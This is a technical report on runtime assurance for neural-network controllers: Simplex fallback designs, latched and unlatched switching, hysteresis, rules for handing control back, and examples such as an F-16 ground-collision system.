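# Fallback controllers that latch until a manual reset, and the rules for returning control to a learned system

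## What a fallback controller is, and what it means for it to latch

A fallback controller is a simple, trusted control program that takes over a machine when the program normally driving it is about to cause harm. Engineers pair controllers this way because the best performers tend to be the hardest to check. A neural network may steer a car or fly in formation better than any rule an engineer could write, but nobody can check everything it might do. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, note that traditional verification of an autonomous controller may require hundreds of billions of hours of testing. Runtime assurance instead leaves the network unverified, monitors the machine in operation, and overrides the network when needed.

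The usual design combines a *learned controller*, which performs well but has no guarantee, with a *fallback controller*, which performs modestly but which engineers can verify. At every time step, a *decision module* picks which of the two is in control. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, borrow the analogy of a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive for as long as the instructor can still step in. They also point out that a safe switching rule is trivial to write, since the fallback could be in control all the time. That would give up the learned controller's better performance, so the difficulty lies in safely using the learned controller as much as possible.

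Names for these parts vary. Musau and colleagues write of a "complex" and a "safety" controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses "high-performance" and "high-assurance", and *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses "nominal" and "backup" policy. "Baseline controller" can refer to either part. It means the fallback in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), but the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists it as a name for the unverified controller. From here on, this report uses learned controller, fallback controller and decision module, whatever terms the source uses.

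### A rover that brakes

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the design with a ground rover that a neural network drives across a field of obstacles towards a target. In the simplest version, all the fallback does is brake as hard as it can.

How much room does that take? Braking from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* lasts *v*/*a* seconds. The speed falls evenly to zero, so the average speed on the way is *v*/2, and the rover covers

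*v*/2 × *v*/*a* = *v*²/(2*a*).

The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and decelerates at 1.6 metres per second squared, so stopping from top speed takes half a second and 20 centimetres. At half that speed it needs 5 centimetres, because stopping distance grows with the square of the speed.

The fallback can therefore prevent a collision if it takes over while the nearest obstacle is farther away than the braking distance, *v*²/(2*a*). The set of states (here, combinations of distance and speed) that meet this condition is the fallback's *recoverable region*. The margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. When the rover brakes straight towards a wall, each centimetre it travels reduces both distances by a centimetre, so the margin stays constant. A rover that starts braking inside the region stays inside it until it stops.

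In Phan and colleagues' general definition, the recoverable region is the largest set of states that contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves when the fallback takes over anywhere inside it. A state can be safe now and still lie outside this region. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but which no controller can save.

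The region of recoverable states depends on the fallback as well as the machine. A rover that could swerve as well as brake could recover from more states. Jäger and colleagues exploit this by giving a path-following robot's decision module several fallbacks. The learned controller keeps driving as long as at least one of them could still bring the robot back.

### Why the fallback has to take over early

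The handover from the learned controller to the fallback is the *forward switch*, and the handover back is the *reverse switch*. The forward switch must happen before the rover reaches the edge of the recoverable region, because the decision module acts only at discrete moments and the rover keeps moving between them.

Suppose the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, and the rover is moving at 0.64 metres per second with a margin of 10 centimetres, well inside the region. The learned controller commands full acceleration for one step. The rover moves 7.2 centimetres closer to the obstacle and reaches 0.8 metres per second, which lengthens its braking distance by another 7.2 centimetres. The step therefore uses 14.4 centimetres of margin, more than the rover had, so the rover will hit the obstacle even though the fallback brakes perfectly at the next decision.

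So the decision module has to check the state that the proposed action would lead to, and reject the action if that state is outside the region. Phan and colleagues list three ways to do this. If the machine behaves predictably, the decision module can simulate one step ahead. It can also compute every state the machine might reach within the step, and reject the action if any of them is outside the region. Or it can skip prediction and use a smaller region, with its edge moved inward by the most the state could change in one step.

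Motor limits and model errors also call for a buffer. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), the fallback is a linear controller that pushes back in proportion to the error, and beyond a certain angle it commands more than the motor can deliver. The switching threshold is therefore strictly below that angle, so the motor can still deliver what the fallback commands when it takes over. Jäger and colleagues found that one step of lookahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as their safety proof. But they needed a more realistic simulator, which included effects those equations leave out, to work out how far ahead the decision module should look on a real robot.

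All this caution reduces performance. Less obviously, the test also reduces it by checking only whether the fallback can rescue the machine, when the learned controller may not need rescuing. Kim and colleagues identify this as a general source of conservatism in such designs. The rover's network might have been about to steer around the obstacle, but if the rover could no longer brake in time, the decision module would take control anyway. How much such a needless intervention reduces performance depends heavily on what happens next, including whether the fallback latches.

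### Latched and unlatched

Hobbs and colleagues divide fallback designs by when the fallback gives up control. An *unlatched* fallback releases control as soon as the condition that triggered it is no longer true, while a *latched* fallback keeps control until a separate *release condition* is met.

Kim and colleagues describe an unlatched design called model predictive shielding. At each update, the decision module simulates running the learned controller for one interval and the fallback after that. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in a set of states where the fallback can keep the machine indefinitely, the learned controller runs for the interval; otherwise the fallback does. The next update repeats the test, regardless of which controller was running before. Hobbs and colleagues note that a latched design needs memory, because the decision module has to keep track of whether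 the fallback is already active. Two rovers at the same spot and speed can therefore have different controllers in charge, because one of them had a close call a second ago.

The tutorial gives three examples of release conditions. For the rover they would look like this:

- **A fixed time.** The fallback keeps control for, say, two seconds after it takes over.
- **A recovered configuration.** The fallback keeps control until the rover is standing still and facing open ground.
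- **A human decision.** The rover stays stopped until an operator has assessed the problem and returns control. Some systems go further and require a computer reset under the operator's supervision.

The first two can be met with nobody present. The third is a *manual reset*, which means the machine cannot undo the switch on its own. Most of this work descends from the early Simplex designs, in which a single unrecoverable command disabled the learned controller until a manual reset.

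How long a fallback can reasonably stay in control depends on what it can do. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which only bring the machine back to safety and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which continue the task at lower performance. A controller that only brakes a rover is a recovery controller, so if it latches, the mission stops until someone resets it manually. A plain autopilot is a reversionary controller, so an aircraft can still fly home after it latches.

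One machine can use both latched and unlatched switches. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, describe a sequence of plans for one spacecraft approaching another. Plan A is the ordinary controller. Plan B is an unlatched filter that may step in and out often. Plan C is a latched fallback for when Plan B is not enough, a fault has undermined its guarantee, or an operator wants to pause and investigate something odd. Plan D, also latched, is meant to prevent complete loss of the spacecraft. A long hold is fairly easy to sustain here because the spacecraft can coast around the target on closed elliptical paths without burning fuel.

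Latching does not make the rover safer in the mathematics. As long as the forward switch is correct, the fallback can take over from the learned controller one step after a handover as well as it could before. Phan and colleagues require only that the reverse switch never fire in a state where the forward switch would also fire. Beyond that, they say, the choice of return rule does not affect safety. The reasons for a permanent latch come from doubts the proof does not cover, such as whether the learned controller is still working as designed. Within the proof, the argument for staying with the fallback is that it avoids chattering.

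### Chattering, and the use of two thresholds

*Chattering* is rapid switching between the two controllers. It happens when the switch to the fallback and the switch back use the same threshold. The fallback improves the situation slightly, so the trigger condition stops being true, and the learned controller returns and quickly makes it true again.

A short calculation with the same rover shows this. The obstacle is a cart moving ahead of the rover at a steady 0.4 metres per second, because the rover would soon come to rest in front of a fixed wall. The decision module is designed for a cart that might stop dead at any moment. The learned controller always commands full acceleration, up to the top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The same rule governs switching to the fallback and back. If the current margin covers what one more step of the learned controller would use up, the learned controller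 drives, and otherwise the fallback brakes.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Gap to cart (cm) | Margin (cm) | Margin the next step would use (cm) | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.80 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | learned |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | fallback |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 22.8 | 10.0 | 14.4 | fallback |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 21.2 | 14.0 | 11.2 | learned |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 14.4 | fallback |
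| 0.5 | 0.48 | 18.0 | 10.8 | 11.2 | fallback |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 18.0 | 14.8 | 8.0 | learned |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 18.0 | 10.8 | 11.2 | fallback |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 18.0 | 14.8 | 8.0 | learned |

From 0.6 seconds on, the last two rows repeat for as long as the cart keeps rolling. The rover trails the cart at a constant 18 centimetres, changing controller ten times a second and alternating between full throttle and full brakes. Nothing unsafe happens, but Hobbs and colleagues write that in real systems this kind of switching causes excessive wear on actuators, interrupts on-board components, and gives passengers an unpleasant ride.

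The standard remedy is *hysteresis*, which means separating the two thresholds so that the learned controller needs a larger margin to regain control than to keep it. If the forward rule stays the same and the learned controller returns only when the margin reaches 30 centimetres, the fallback still takes over at 0.1 seconds. It now brakes to a standstill by 0.6 seconds, when the cart has pulled 26 centimetres ahead. At 0.7 seconds the gap is 30 centimetres and the learned controller returns. It accelerates, catches up, and triggers the forward switch again at 1.3 seconds. The controllers now change over twice every 1.2 seconds instead of twelve times.

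This rover's fallback technically meets the definition of latched, because its release condition differs from its trigger, but Dunlap and colleagues use the word only for longer holds. The distinction is blurry in practice, and it matters less than how strict the release condition is.

There are several ways to set the second threshold. Jäger and colleagues use an energy-like function to measure how far their robot is from steady tracking, and return control only when the function's value falls to a chosen fraction of the limit within which they have proved the fallback stable. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the decision module returns control to the learned controller if it estimates, from the current safety margin and how fast it is changing, that the forward switch is unlikely to fire for at least a set number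 of steps. Using the fastest possible change instead of the current one would guarantee that the switch doesn't fire during those steps, but might leave the fallback in charge longer than desired. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a *dwell time*, a minimum period that the fallback must stay in charge so that the machine can settle before another switch.

None of these rules changes the learned controller. In the cart example, the rover still runs up behind the cart every 1.2 seconds because control returns to the same controller that caused the problem. A higher return threshold would only make the cycle longer.

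## The original Simplex design: one switch, then a human reset

The first fallback systems of this kind used a design called the Simplex architecture, which engineers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed in the 1990s as a way to change the control software of a factory or a radar while it kept running. They were guarding against mistakes in newly installed programs. They did not need a rule for handing control back, because nobody wanted a faulty program in charge again until somebody had fixed it.

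*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) tells of a research department that demonstrated a way to improve a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted it. The software change was small, but it meant modifying several hundred lines of code on a network of industrial controllers. The technician who wrote that code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. In another story from the paper, a factory that already ran controllers from five vendors bought a better machine from a sixth. Engineers could install it safely only by testing at length while the factory was shut down, and the integration cost several times the price of the machine. *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, also by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, describes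 similar trouble with off-the-shelf components, where vendors drive the upgrades and some new versions inevitably have bugs.

Redundant computers did not help with software upgrades. The standard practice was to run copies of one program on several computers and use the majority's output. If an engineer upgrades one of three computers, the two old copies outvote it, and the plant behaves as before, however good the upgrade is. If the engineer upgrades two, the new version wins the vote, and any bugs in it affect the plant. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox.

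Their solution was to stop comparing outputs, because two controllers can send different commands and both meet the plant's requirements, just as an airliner's oxygen masks and its pressurized cabin both keep passengers alive. A Simplex system instead judges a new controller by its effect on the plant. The designers divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. The new controller stays in charge as long as the plant stays in an operational state. If the plant leaves those states, a simpler controller that engineers already trust takes over. This is the same arrangement as the rover's network and brakes, except that the new controller is a newly written program instead of a network.

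### Installing a controller in four stages

The 1995 report breaks an upgrade into stages:

1. The system creates the new software unit alongside the old one.
2. The new unit receives live inputs, plus any information it needs about the current state, and starts computing. The system monitors its output but does not use it.
3. The upgrade manager waits until the new unit's output has settled.
4. The system turns off the old unit's output and turns on the new one's. It can then delete the old unit.

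The second stage exists because a controller that starts cold can jolt the plant. If several units have to change at once, the manager waits for all of them to settle before switching them together. If any switch fails, the system can automatically return to the old units and abort the upgrade. The procedure has no retry step, so the old software runs until somebody starts another upgrade.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only while a controller keeps correcting it. They ran the controller on a personal computer and invited audience members to rewrite its code while it was running and put in any bug they wanted. An upgrade could improve the control of the pendulum but could not make it worse. The bugs stayed in the code after the trusted controller had rescued the rod, so returning control as soon as the rod was upright would have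 returned it to the same faulty code.

A second prototype ran on three computers. One, the leader, controls the plant while the others check whether it meets the requirements. If a majority of the checkers find that it does not, they "impeach" the leader, and one of them takes over within two sampling periods of the slowest computer. The two remaining computers then continue as a pair. The design tolerates an attacker with full administrator rights on one of the three machines. Sha and colleagues give no rule by which an impeached leader rejoins, although an operator can rearrange the group while it runs.

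### How permanent the switch was

Phan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the original Simplex had no reverse switch, and that a controller that failed stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. The earlier literature only partly supports this account.

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies the design to plasma-enhanced chemical vapor deposition, a standard process in making computer chips. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presents it as a way to change software in a running system. Both abstracts discuss introducing a new controller safely, but neither mentions how a failed one regains control. Nor does the abstract of *Dependable system upgrade* (1998), which is about closing the gap between how fast industry invents technologies and how fast it adopts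 them. *Consistency in Dynamic Reconfiguration* describes a system with several variants of a controller. When the system detects a fault in the variant in charge, another variant takes over, and the safety controller takes over only if necessary.

Lui Sha, one of the inventors of Simplex, provides the clearest evidence against a permanent switch. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, his position paper from about 2008, restates the rule from the 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The system checks each command before executing it, rejects the command if it might lead to instability, and otherwise executes it.

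Sha illustrates the principle with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list first. It may rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any. If it takes too long, or a verified checker finds the order wrong, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The scheme doesn't bar the fast program from sorting the next list. The paper's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary one can stabilize it.

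Readers of the 2001 article describe it in similar terms. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes an architecture that switches between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on the article, summarizes it as a system that can repair itself when complex components fail. Two-way switching predates the article. Ferreira and Krogh (1998), in *Switching Controllers Based on Neural Networks Estimates of Stability Regions*, built a switching rule for Simplex that chose a controller anew in every control period, and tried it on the level control of a submerged vessel.

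The permanent switch seems to have come more from what people used Simplex for, which was installing new software, than from its safety rule. Engineers have good reason to take a failing new version out of service, but a rule that checks commands one at a time works without that precaution.

Designers can still give four reasons for latching a fallback until a person resets it, and all four made sense for software upgrades. Some of these reasons are weaker when an unusual situation, such as a gust of wind, triggers the fallback and the controller has no bug.

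### A bug outlasts the emergency

After the fallback has brought the pendulum upright again, the program still has the bug that made it fail. If the new version has a wrong sign in its control law, a return rule that checks only the rod leads to the same cycle of failure and rescue as with the rover and the cart. Other bugs cause failures less often. A program that fails only when a counter overflows might run for another month after the rescue, and keeping it switched out for that month could be worse than an occasional rescue.

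Many triggers are not caused by bugs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a rover whose mission planner has a fallback for a low battery, which sends the rover back to the last power station it visited. If that fallback latched permanently, the rover would recharge once and never visit another target. In the laboratory testbed that Crenshaw worked on, cars stop when the vision system cannot locate them well enough. Once it locates a car again, there may be nothing to repair.

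Latching because the fault persists makes sense when its cause is likely to act again soon after control returns, whether or not that cause is a bug. A bent wheel isn't a bug, but it will cause trouble after every return. A neural network that steers badly in heavy rain has a lasting weakness, but that weakness does no harm once the rain stops.

### A proof about one switch is shorter

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) defines separate operators for one-way and two-way switching. The one-way operator runs the learned controller while a condition *C* holds, then runs the fallback. The two-way operator adds a second condition, *C*′, that governs the return to the learned controller. A run with two-way switching is a chain of segments, with the learned controller in charge during the even-numbered segments, starting from 0, and the fallback in charge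 during the odd ones. This chain may never end, whereas a run with a one-way fallback has at most two segments. The paper also notes that its existing operators would have been enough to define the two-way one, so two-way switching adds little formal machinery.

For a single machine whose decision module checks every step, there is almost no extra work. As with the rover, the machine is still in the recoverable region one step later whichever controller acts, and the same reasoning applies to each later step, however many switches there have been. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) uses a short induction of this type to prove that a design with a reverse switch is safe.

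Returning control is harder in machines with several interacting components. In the rover of Phan, Yang and colleagues, the mission planner and the navigation component each have their own fallback. When the planner sends the rover to recharge, it relies on navigation to get there within an energy budget, which only navigation's fallback guarantees. The two components therefore have to switch together. A return would need the same coordination, because the guarantee would lapse if navigation's unverified controller came back halfway to the power station. With *n* such components there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of active controllers, or 1,024 for ten components. If each of the ten can switch only once, the combination changes at most ten times in a run, but allowing returns removes that limit.

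A permanent latch also reduces the number of components that must keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex protects only against faults in the unverified controller, and only if the fallback and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle. After a permanent latch, the decision module makes no more decisions, so a flaw in it can do no further damage. Each return to the unverified controller makes the machine depend on that module again. This reason for latching applies to unusual situations as much as to bugs.

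### Switching can do harm of its own

Two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when they alternate. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target is a pair of numbers, (*x*, *y*). At each step, controller A turns (*x*, *y*) into (2*y*, 0), and controller B turns it into (0, 2*x*). Either controller alone brings the deviation to (0, 0) within two steps. But if the deviation starts at (1, 0) and the controllers alternate, with B going first, it becomes (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), doubling at every step.

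In a Simplex system this growth would stop before the machine left the recoverable region, because the decision module would reject the learned controller's next command and leave the fallback in control. The machine would still swing back and forth inside the region. A dwell time also prevents this swinging. If each controller in the example has to stay active for at least two steps, the deviation is gone before the next switch. Ferreira and Krogh instead derived conditions under which their switching rule keeps the whole system stable.

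Even a single handover can be too abrupt. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) describes classic Simplex as a weighted sum of the two controllers' outputs, with weights that jump from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. It cites pacemakers as an example of a device sensitive to minute changes in control actions, and proposes varying the weights during operation to blend the two outputs. Designers could also borrow from the 1995 upgrade procedure and let a returning controller compute on live inputs until its output settles.

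These problems depend on how often and how abruptly the controllers switch, not on whether a bug or a gust of wind triggered the switch. They are good reasons to return control slowly, but they do little to justify making the machine wait for a person.

### Someone has to find out what happened

A decision module detects that the machine is about to leave the recoverable region but doesn't identify the cause. With software upgrades, a person had to investigate the cause anyway, because the fix was to rewrite the code. The manual reset added almost no extra work, since the repaired version could be installed as the next upgrade.

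A neural network has no faulty line of code for an engineer to find. Retraining might help, but nobody can do that on the spot. A person can, however, notice a bent wheel or a dirty camera, or confirm that whatever caused the network's error has gone.

A human reset is therefore only as useful as the inspection before it. Checking the sensors and reading the log adds information that the decision module doesn't have, but without an inspection the reset only adds delay. The system could instead log the event and return control to the learned controller before an engineer reads the log. That is sensible if another trigger would do little harm, but reckless if it might kill someone.

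### What a permanent latch costs

A simple model gives a sense of the trade-off. All of its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose that at every step in which the learned controller is in charge, there is a probability *p* that the forward switch triggers, regardless of what happened before. The run lasts *T* steps. With a permanent latch, the learned controller is still in charge after *k* steps only if none of them caused a trigger, which has probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Adding this up over the run and dividing by *T* gives the expected fraction of time under the learned controller:

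(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ) / (*pT*).

With automatic return, the learned controller runs for 1/*p* steps on average before a trigger, and the fallback then runs for *D* steps on average. Over a long run, the learned controller's share is

(1/*p*) / (1/*p* + *D*) = 1 / (1 + *pD*).

The same formula applies to a human reset, with a larger *D*. Suppose *p* is 0.001, *T* is 10,000, and each step is worth 1 under the learned controller and 0.3 under the fallback.

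| Design | Steps in fallback after a trigger | Time under learned controller | Average reward per step | Expected triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent latch | rest of the run | 10% | 0.37 | 1 |
| Human reset | 2,000 | 33% | 0.53 | 3.3 |
| Automatic return | 50 | 95% | 0.97 | 9.5 |

The rover's decision module ran at ten steps a second. At that rate, this run would last about 17 minutes, and the learned controller would trigger the fallback about every 100 seconds. Automatic return would take five seconds, and the human reset a little over three minutes.

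A permanent latch reduces use of the learned controller much more in long runs than in short ones. In a run of 100 steps, the permanently latched design would use the learned controller 95% of the time, because most such runs end before anything triggers the switch. That share falls to 63% at 1,000 steps and to the 10% in the table at 10,000. A permanent latch hardly matters on a short flight but could severely hurt the performance of a warehouse robot that runs all year. Researchers have measured losses from one-way switching in simulated driving, where the losses also depend on the route and the controllers.

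### Counting the triggers

Automatic return looks clearly better in the table, but it has 9.5 triggers, compared with one for the permanent latch. On each trigger, the decision module might react too late, the fallback might fail, or hard braking might injure a passenger. The expected harm per trigger is *h*, in units of one step's reward under the learned controller.

Automatic return gains about 8,500 extra steps of learned control, each worth 0.7 more than a fallback step, for a total of about 5,970. It also causes about 8.5 extra triggers. The gain and the added risk balance when *h*, the expected loss per trigger, is about 700. If a crash is as bad as losing a million steps of reward, automatic return is better as long as fewer than 7 triggers in 10,000 end in a crash.

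A quicker way to get this number is to multiply the learned controller's average of 1/*p* = 1,000 steps per trigger by the gain of 0.7 per step, which gives 0.7/*p* = 700 per trigger. Neither the length of the run nor the time spent in the fallback affects the result.

This means that, as long as *p* stays the same, no value of *h* makes it best to use the learned controller until the first trigger and then never again. If *h* is above 700, the learned controller isn't worth using even before the first trigger, because the same tradeoff applies to the first 1,000 steps as to the next 1,000. If *h* is below 700, it's worth bringing back after every trigger. A permanent latch can be the best choice only if a trigger changes what one should expect from the learned controller afterwards.

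Suppose, for example, that the first trigger comes after about 1,000 steps and reveals a lasting fault that raises *p* to 0.1. With automatic return, the learned controller then runs for 10 steps on average before the fallback takes over for 50. It runs for about 17% of the remaining 9,000 steps and triggers the fallback about 150 more times. The average reward is 0.42 per step, not much better than the 0.3 from staying with the fallback. The break-even harm falls from 700 to 7.

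A designer usually won't know which case applies. If the first trigger has a 10% chance of revealing such a fault, and automatic return is the only alternative to latching, the break-even harm is about 240. The fault case accounts for about two thirds of the expected extra triggers but only 2% of the gain.

But the designer can do better than choosing once and for all, because a faulty controller soon triggers the switch again. With *p* at 0.1, the chance of another trigger within 50 steps of learned control is 99.5%. With *p* at 0.001, it is about 5%. Suppose the system returns control automatically but latches until a manual reset if two returns in a row each end within 50 steps. A faulty controller would then almost always be shut out after two more triggers instead of 150, while a healthy one would have only about a 2% chance of being shut out during the whole run. This works only because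 the fault in the example occurs so often. Counting triggers would not catch a rare and deadly fault, and for that the designer would need to know more about the cause than how many triggers there were.

The model also assumes that triggers are independent, which makes quick returns look better than they are. Hazards tend to cluster, so a controller that has just had trouble at a busy junction, for example, is probably still there.

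### A research agenda with no return rule

Current plans for AI-driven machines don't always address how control returns to the learned system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) sets out a research agenda for machines such as cars and drones that use foundation models, the large general-purpose neural networks behind chatbots and image recognition. The agenda relies on a Simplex architecture to keep these machines safe in operation.

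In the agenda's description of the forward switch, formal verification supplies the conditions that the monitor checks, and testing supplies thresholds that engineers can't derive from a formal model. If a single action would break a constraint, a shield can reject or modify it while the learned controller stays in control. If the assumptions behind the learned controller fail, or if correcting single actions is no longer enough, control passes to a verified safe controller, which might brake, hover or abort the mission.

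Zheng and colleagues give no rule for returning control, either in the part on runtime assurance or in the list of research challenges. The learned controller has authority only while its supporting assumptions hold, which could mean that it regains control as soon as they hold again. But the paper doesn't specify for how long the assumptions must hold, by what margin, or whether a person has to agree. Zheng and colleagues call for research on "predictive handoff" and want operators to know why an intervention happened and whether the safe controller has taken over.

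One agenda is weak evidence about a whole field, and engineers who design particular controllers often do specify when control returns. The path-following robot of Jäger and colleagues, also from October 2026, has an explicit return threshold. Until the robot reaches it, the system checks in every control cycle whether another of its fallbacks would do better.

The gap matters more for the machines in the agenda than it would have for the pendulum. A visitor's bug stayed in the code until somebody removed it, so it made sense to wait for a person. Zheng and colleagues list triggers that include rising uncertainty, missing observations and environments that differ from the training data. Some of these pass in seconds, and others last until somebody retrains the network. In the model above, that difference in duration separates a tolerable harm of 700 per trigger from one of 7.

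## Holding the fallback until a test or a timer is met: Auto GCAS and a path-tracking robot

The F-16 fighter jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a fallback that overrides a human pilot. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. It holds this maneuver until the flight path is clear, then returns control to the pilot without a reset. The pilot plays the role of the learned controller here, since nobody can verify in advance everything either one will do.

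In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for him to recover. Auto GCAS started the pull-up as the instructor made the third call, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

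### Why the pull-up has to continue

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Auto GCAS builds a profile of the highest terrain ahead of the jet and constantly recalculates the path a pull-up would follow. If that path would hit the terrain, the system starts the pull-up.

Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 200 metres per second, and the pull-up bends its path upwards at four times the acceleration of gravity. The jet then follows an arc with a radius of about 1,020 metres and loses 137 metres of height before it is level, so without safety buffers the system has to trigger at 137 metres. Halfway through the arc, the jet is diving at 15 degrees. It is 35 metres up and needs 35 metres to level off, so its margin is the same as when the pull-up began. The braking rover's margin also stayed constant.

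An unlatched system could release control at this point, because a slightly better pull-up than predicted would make the trigger condition false. An unconscious pilot would then hit the ground in about 0.7 seconds. Auto GCAS instead keeps control until the jet's own flight path clears the terrain. Over flat ground, this happens when the jet is level, about 2.7 seconds after the pull-up began. Hobbs and colleagues call this a temporary latch.

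The release condition depends only on the aircraft's path, so Auto GCAS returns control even if the pilot is still unconscious. The remaining protection is that Auto GCAS can trigger again. A conscious pilot can interrupt the maneuver at any time.

### Nuisance freedom

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues write that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, meaning a pull-up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that the main limitation of these systems was excessive nuisance warnings, which pilots quickly learned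 to ignore.

A fallback is *nuisance-free* if it overrides the primary controller only when it has to. For Auto GCAS, this means pulling up only after an alert pilot would already have done so. In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The researchers measured each recovery by its *time available*, which is zero if the aircraft would just scrape the ground. Based on the results, they counted a pull-up as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available. For low flying, pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

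Nuisance freedom also affects when the fallback should return control. One measure Hobbs and colleagues propose for comparing designs is the number of seconds or time steps the fallback is in control, so an unnecessarily long hold counts against a design even if the trigger was justified. Accordingly, Auto GCAS is required to end the maneuver as soon as it determines that the aircraft will clear the terrain.

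The public figures for Auto GCAS are good. Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that supplies its combat aircraft, reports 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic fly-ups and no failures. Hobbs and colleagues give a reliability of 98%, which presumably measures something else. The system entered service in 2014, and the Air Force Research Laboratory has credited it with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* page lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These counts leave out how often the system has pulled up unnecessarily in service.

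### What a standard and a proof framework require

Auto GCAS has a single maneuver and a clear sign that the maneuver has worked. General guidance for aircraft has to cover fallbacks that lack one or both of these.

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes a draft second edition of an industry standard for unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to certify in the usual way. The standards organization ASTM published the first edition in 2017. In the draft, a monitor hands control to a recovery function when the aircraft crosses a trigger threshold. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, write that returning control "may be desirable" once the aircraft is back in its normal operating region, and that designers must then deal with chattering and keep the switching stable, but the draft doesn't prescribe how.

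That allows very different designs. One of the draft's appendices uses Auto GCAS as an example. Another describes a German cargo drone that terminates its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so it needs no rule for returning control.

NASA's framework is more exact. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) proves its results in a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof. In the basic version, the learned controller may be in control only while a condition *M* holds. When *M* fails, the fallback takes over and may run for any length of time, even if *M* becomes true again, so the safety proof holds however long the latch lasts.

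An extended version adds a second condition, *N*, which the system monitors while the fallback is in charge. The fallback can keep control while *N* holds, and the designer has to prove that whenever *N* is false, *M* is true. This is Phan and colleagues' requirement that the reverse switch never fire where the forward switch would. The designer also has to prove three things about safety:

- The system starts in a safe state, with either *M* true or the fallback able to take over.
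- A monitored run of the learned controller from a safe state ends in a safe state, again with either *M* true or the fallback able to take over.
- The fallback keeps the system safe from any state in which it can take over.

Under a separate rule for returning to normal, if at least one run of the fallback makes *M* true again, then at least one run of the whole system does too. The rule doesn't guarantee this for every run, so a proof that uses only this rule doesn't exclude a fallback that in some runs never returns control.

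One of the paper's examples is a drone that meets another aircraft head-on. The fallback moves the drone sideways while it keeps flying forwards. It has to trigger before the gap shrinks to

*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)),

where *D* is the required separation, *V* the top speed of each aircraft, τ the longest time between checks and *A* the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the drone needs to move a distance *D* sideways. With *D* at 20 metres, *V* at 10 metres per second, τ at half a second and *A* at 2.5 metres per second squared, the trigger distance is 110 metres.

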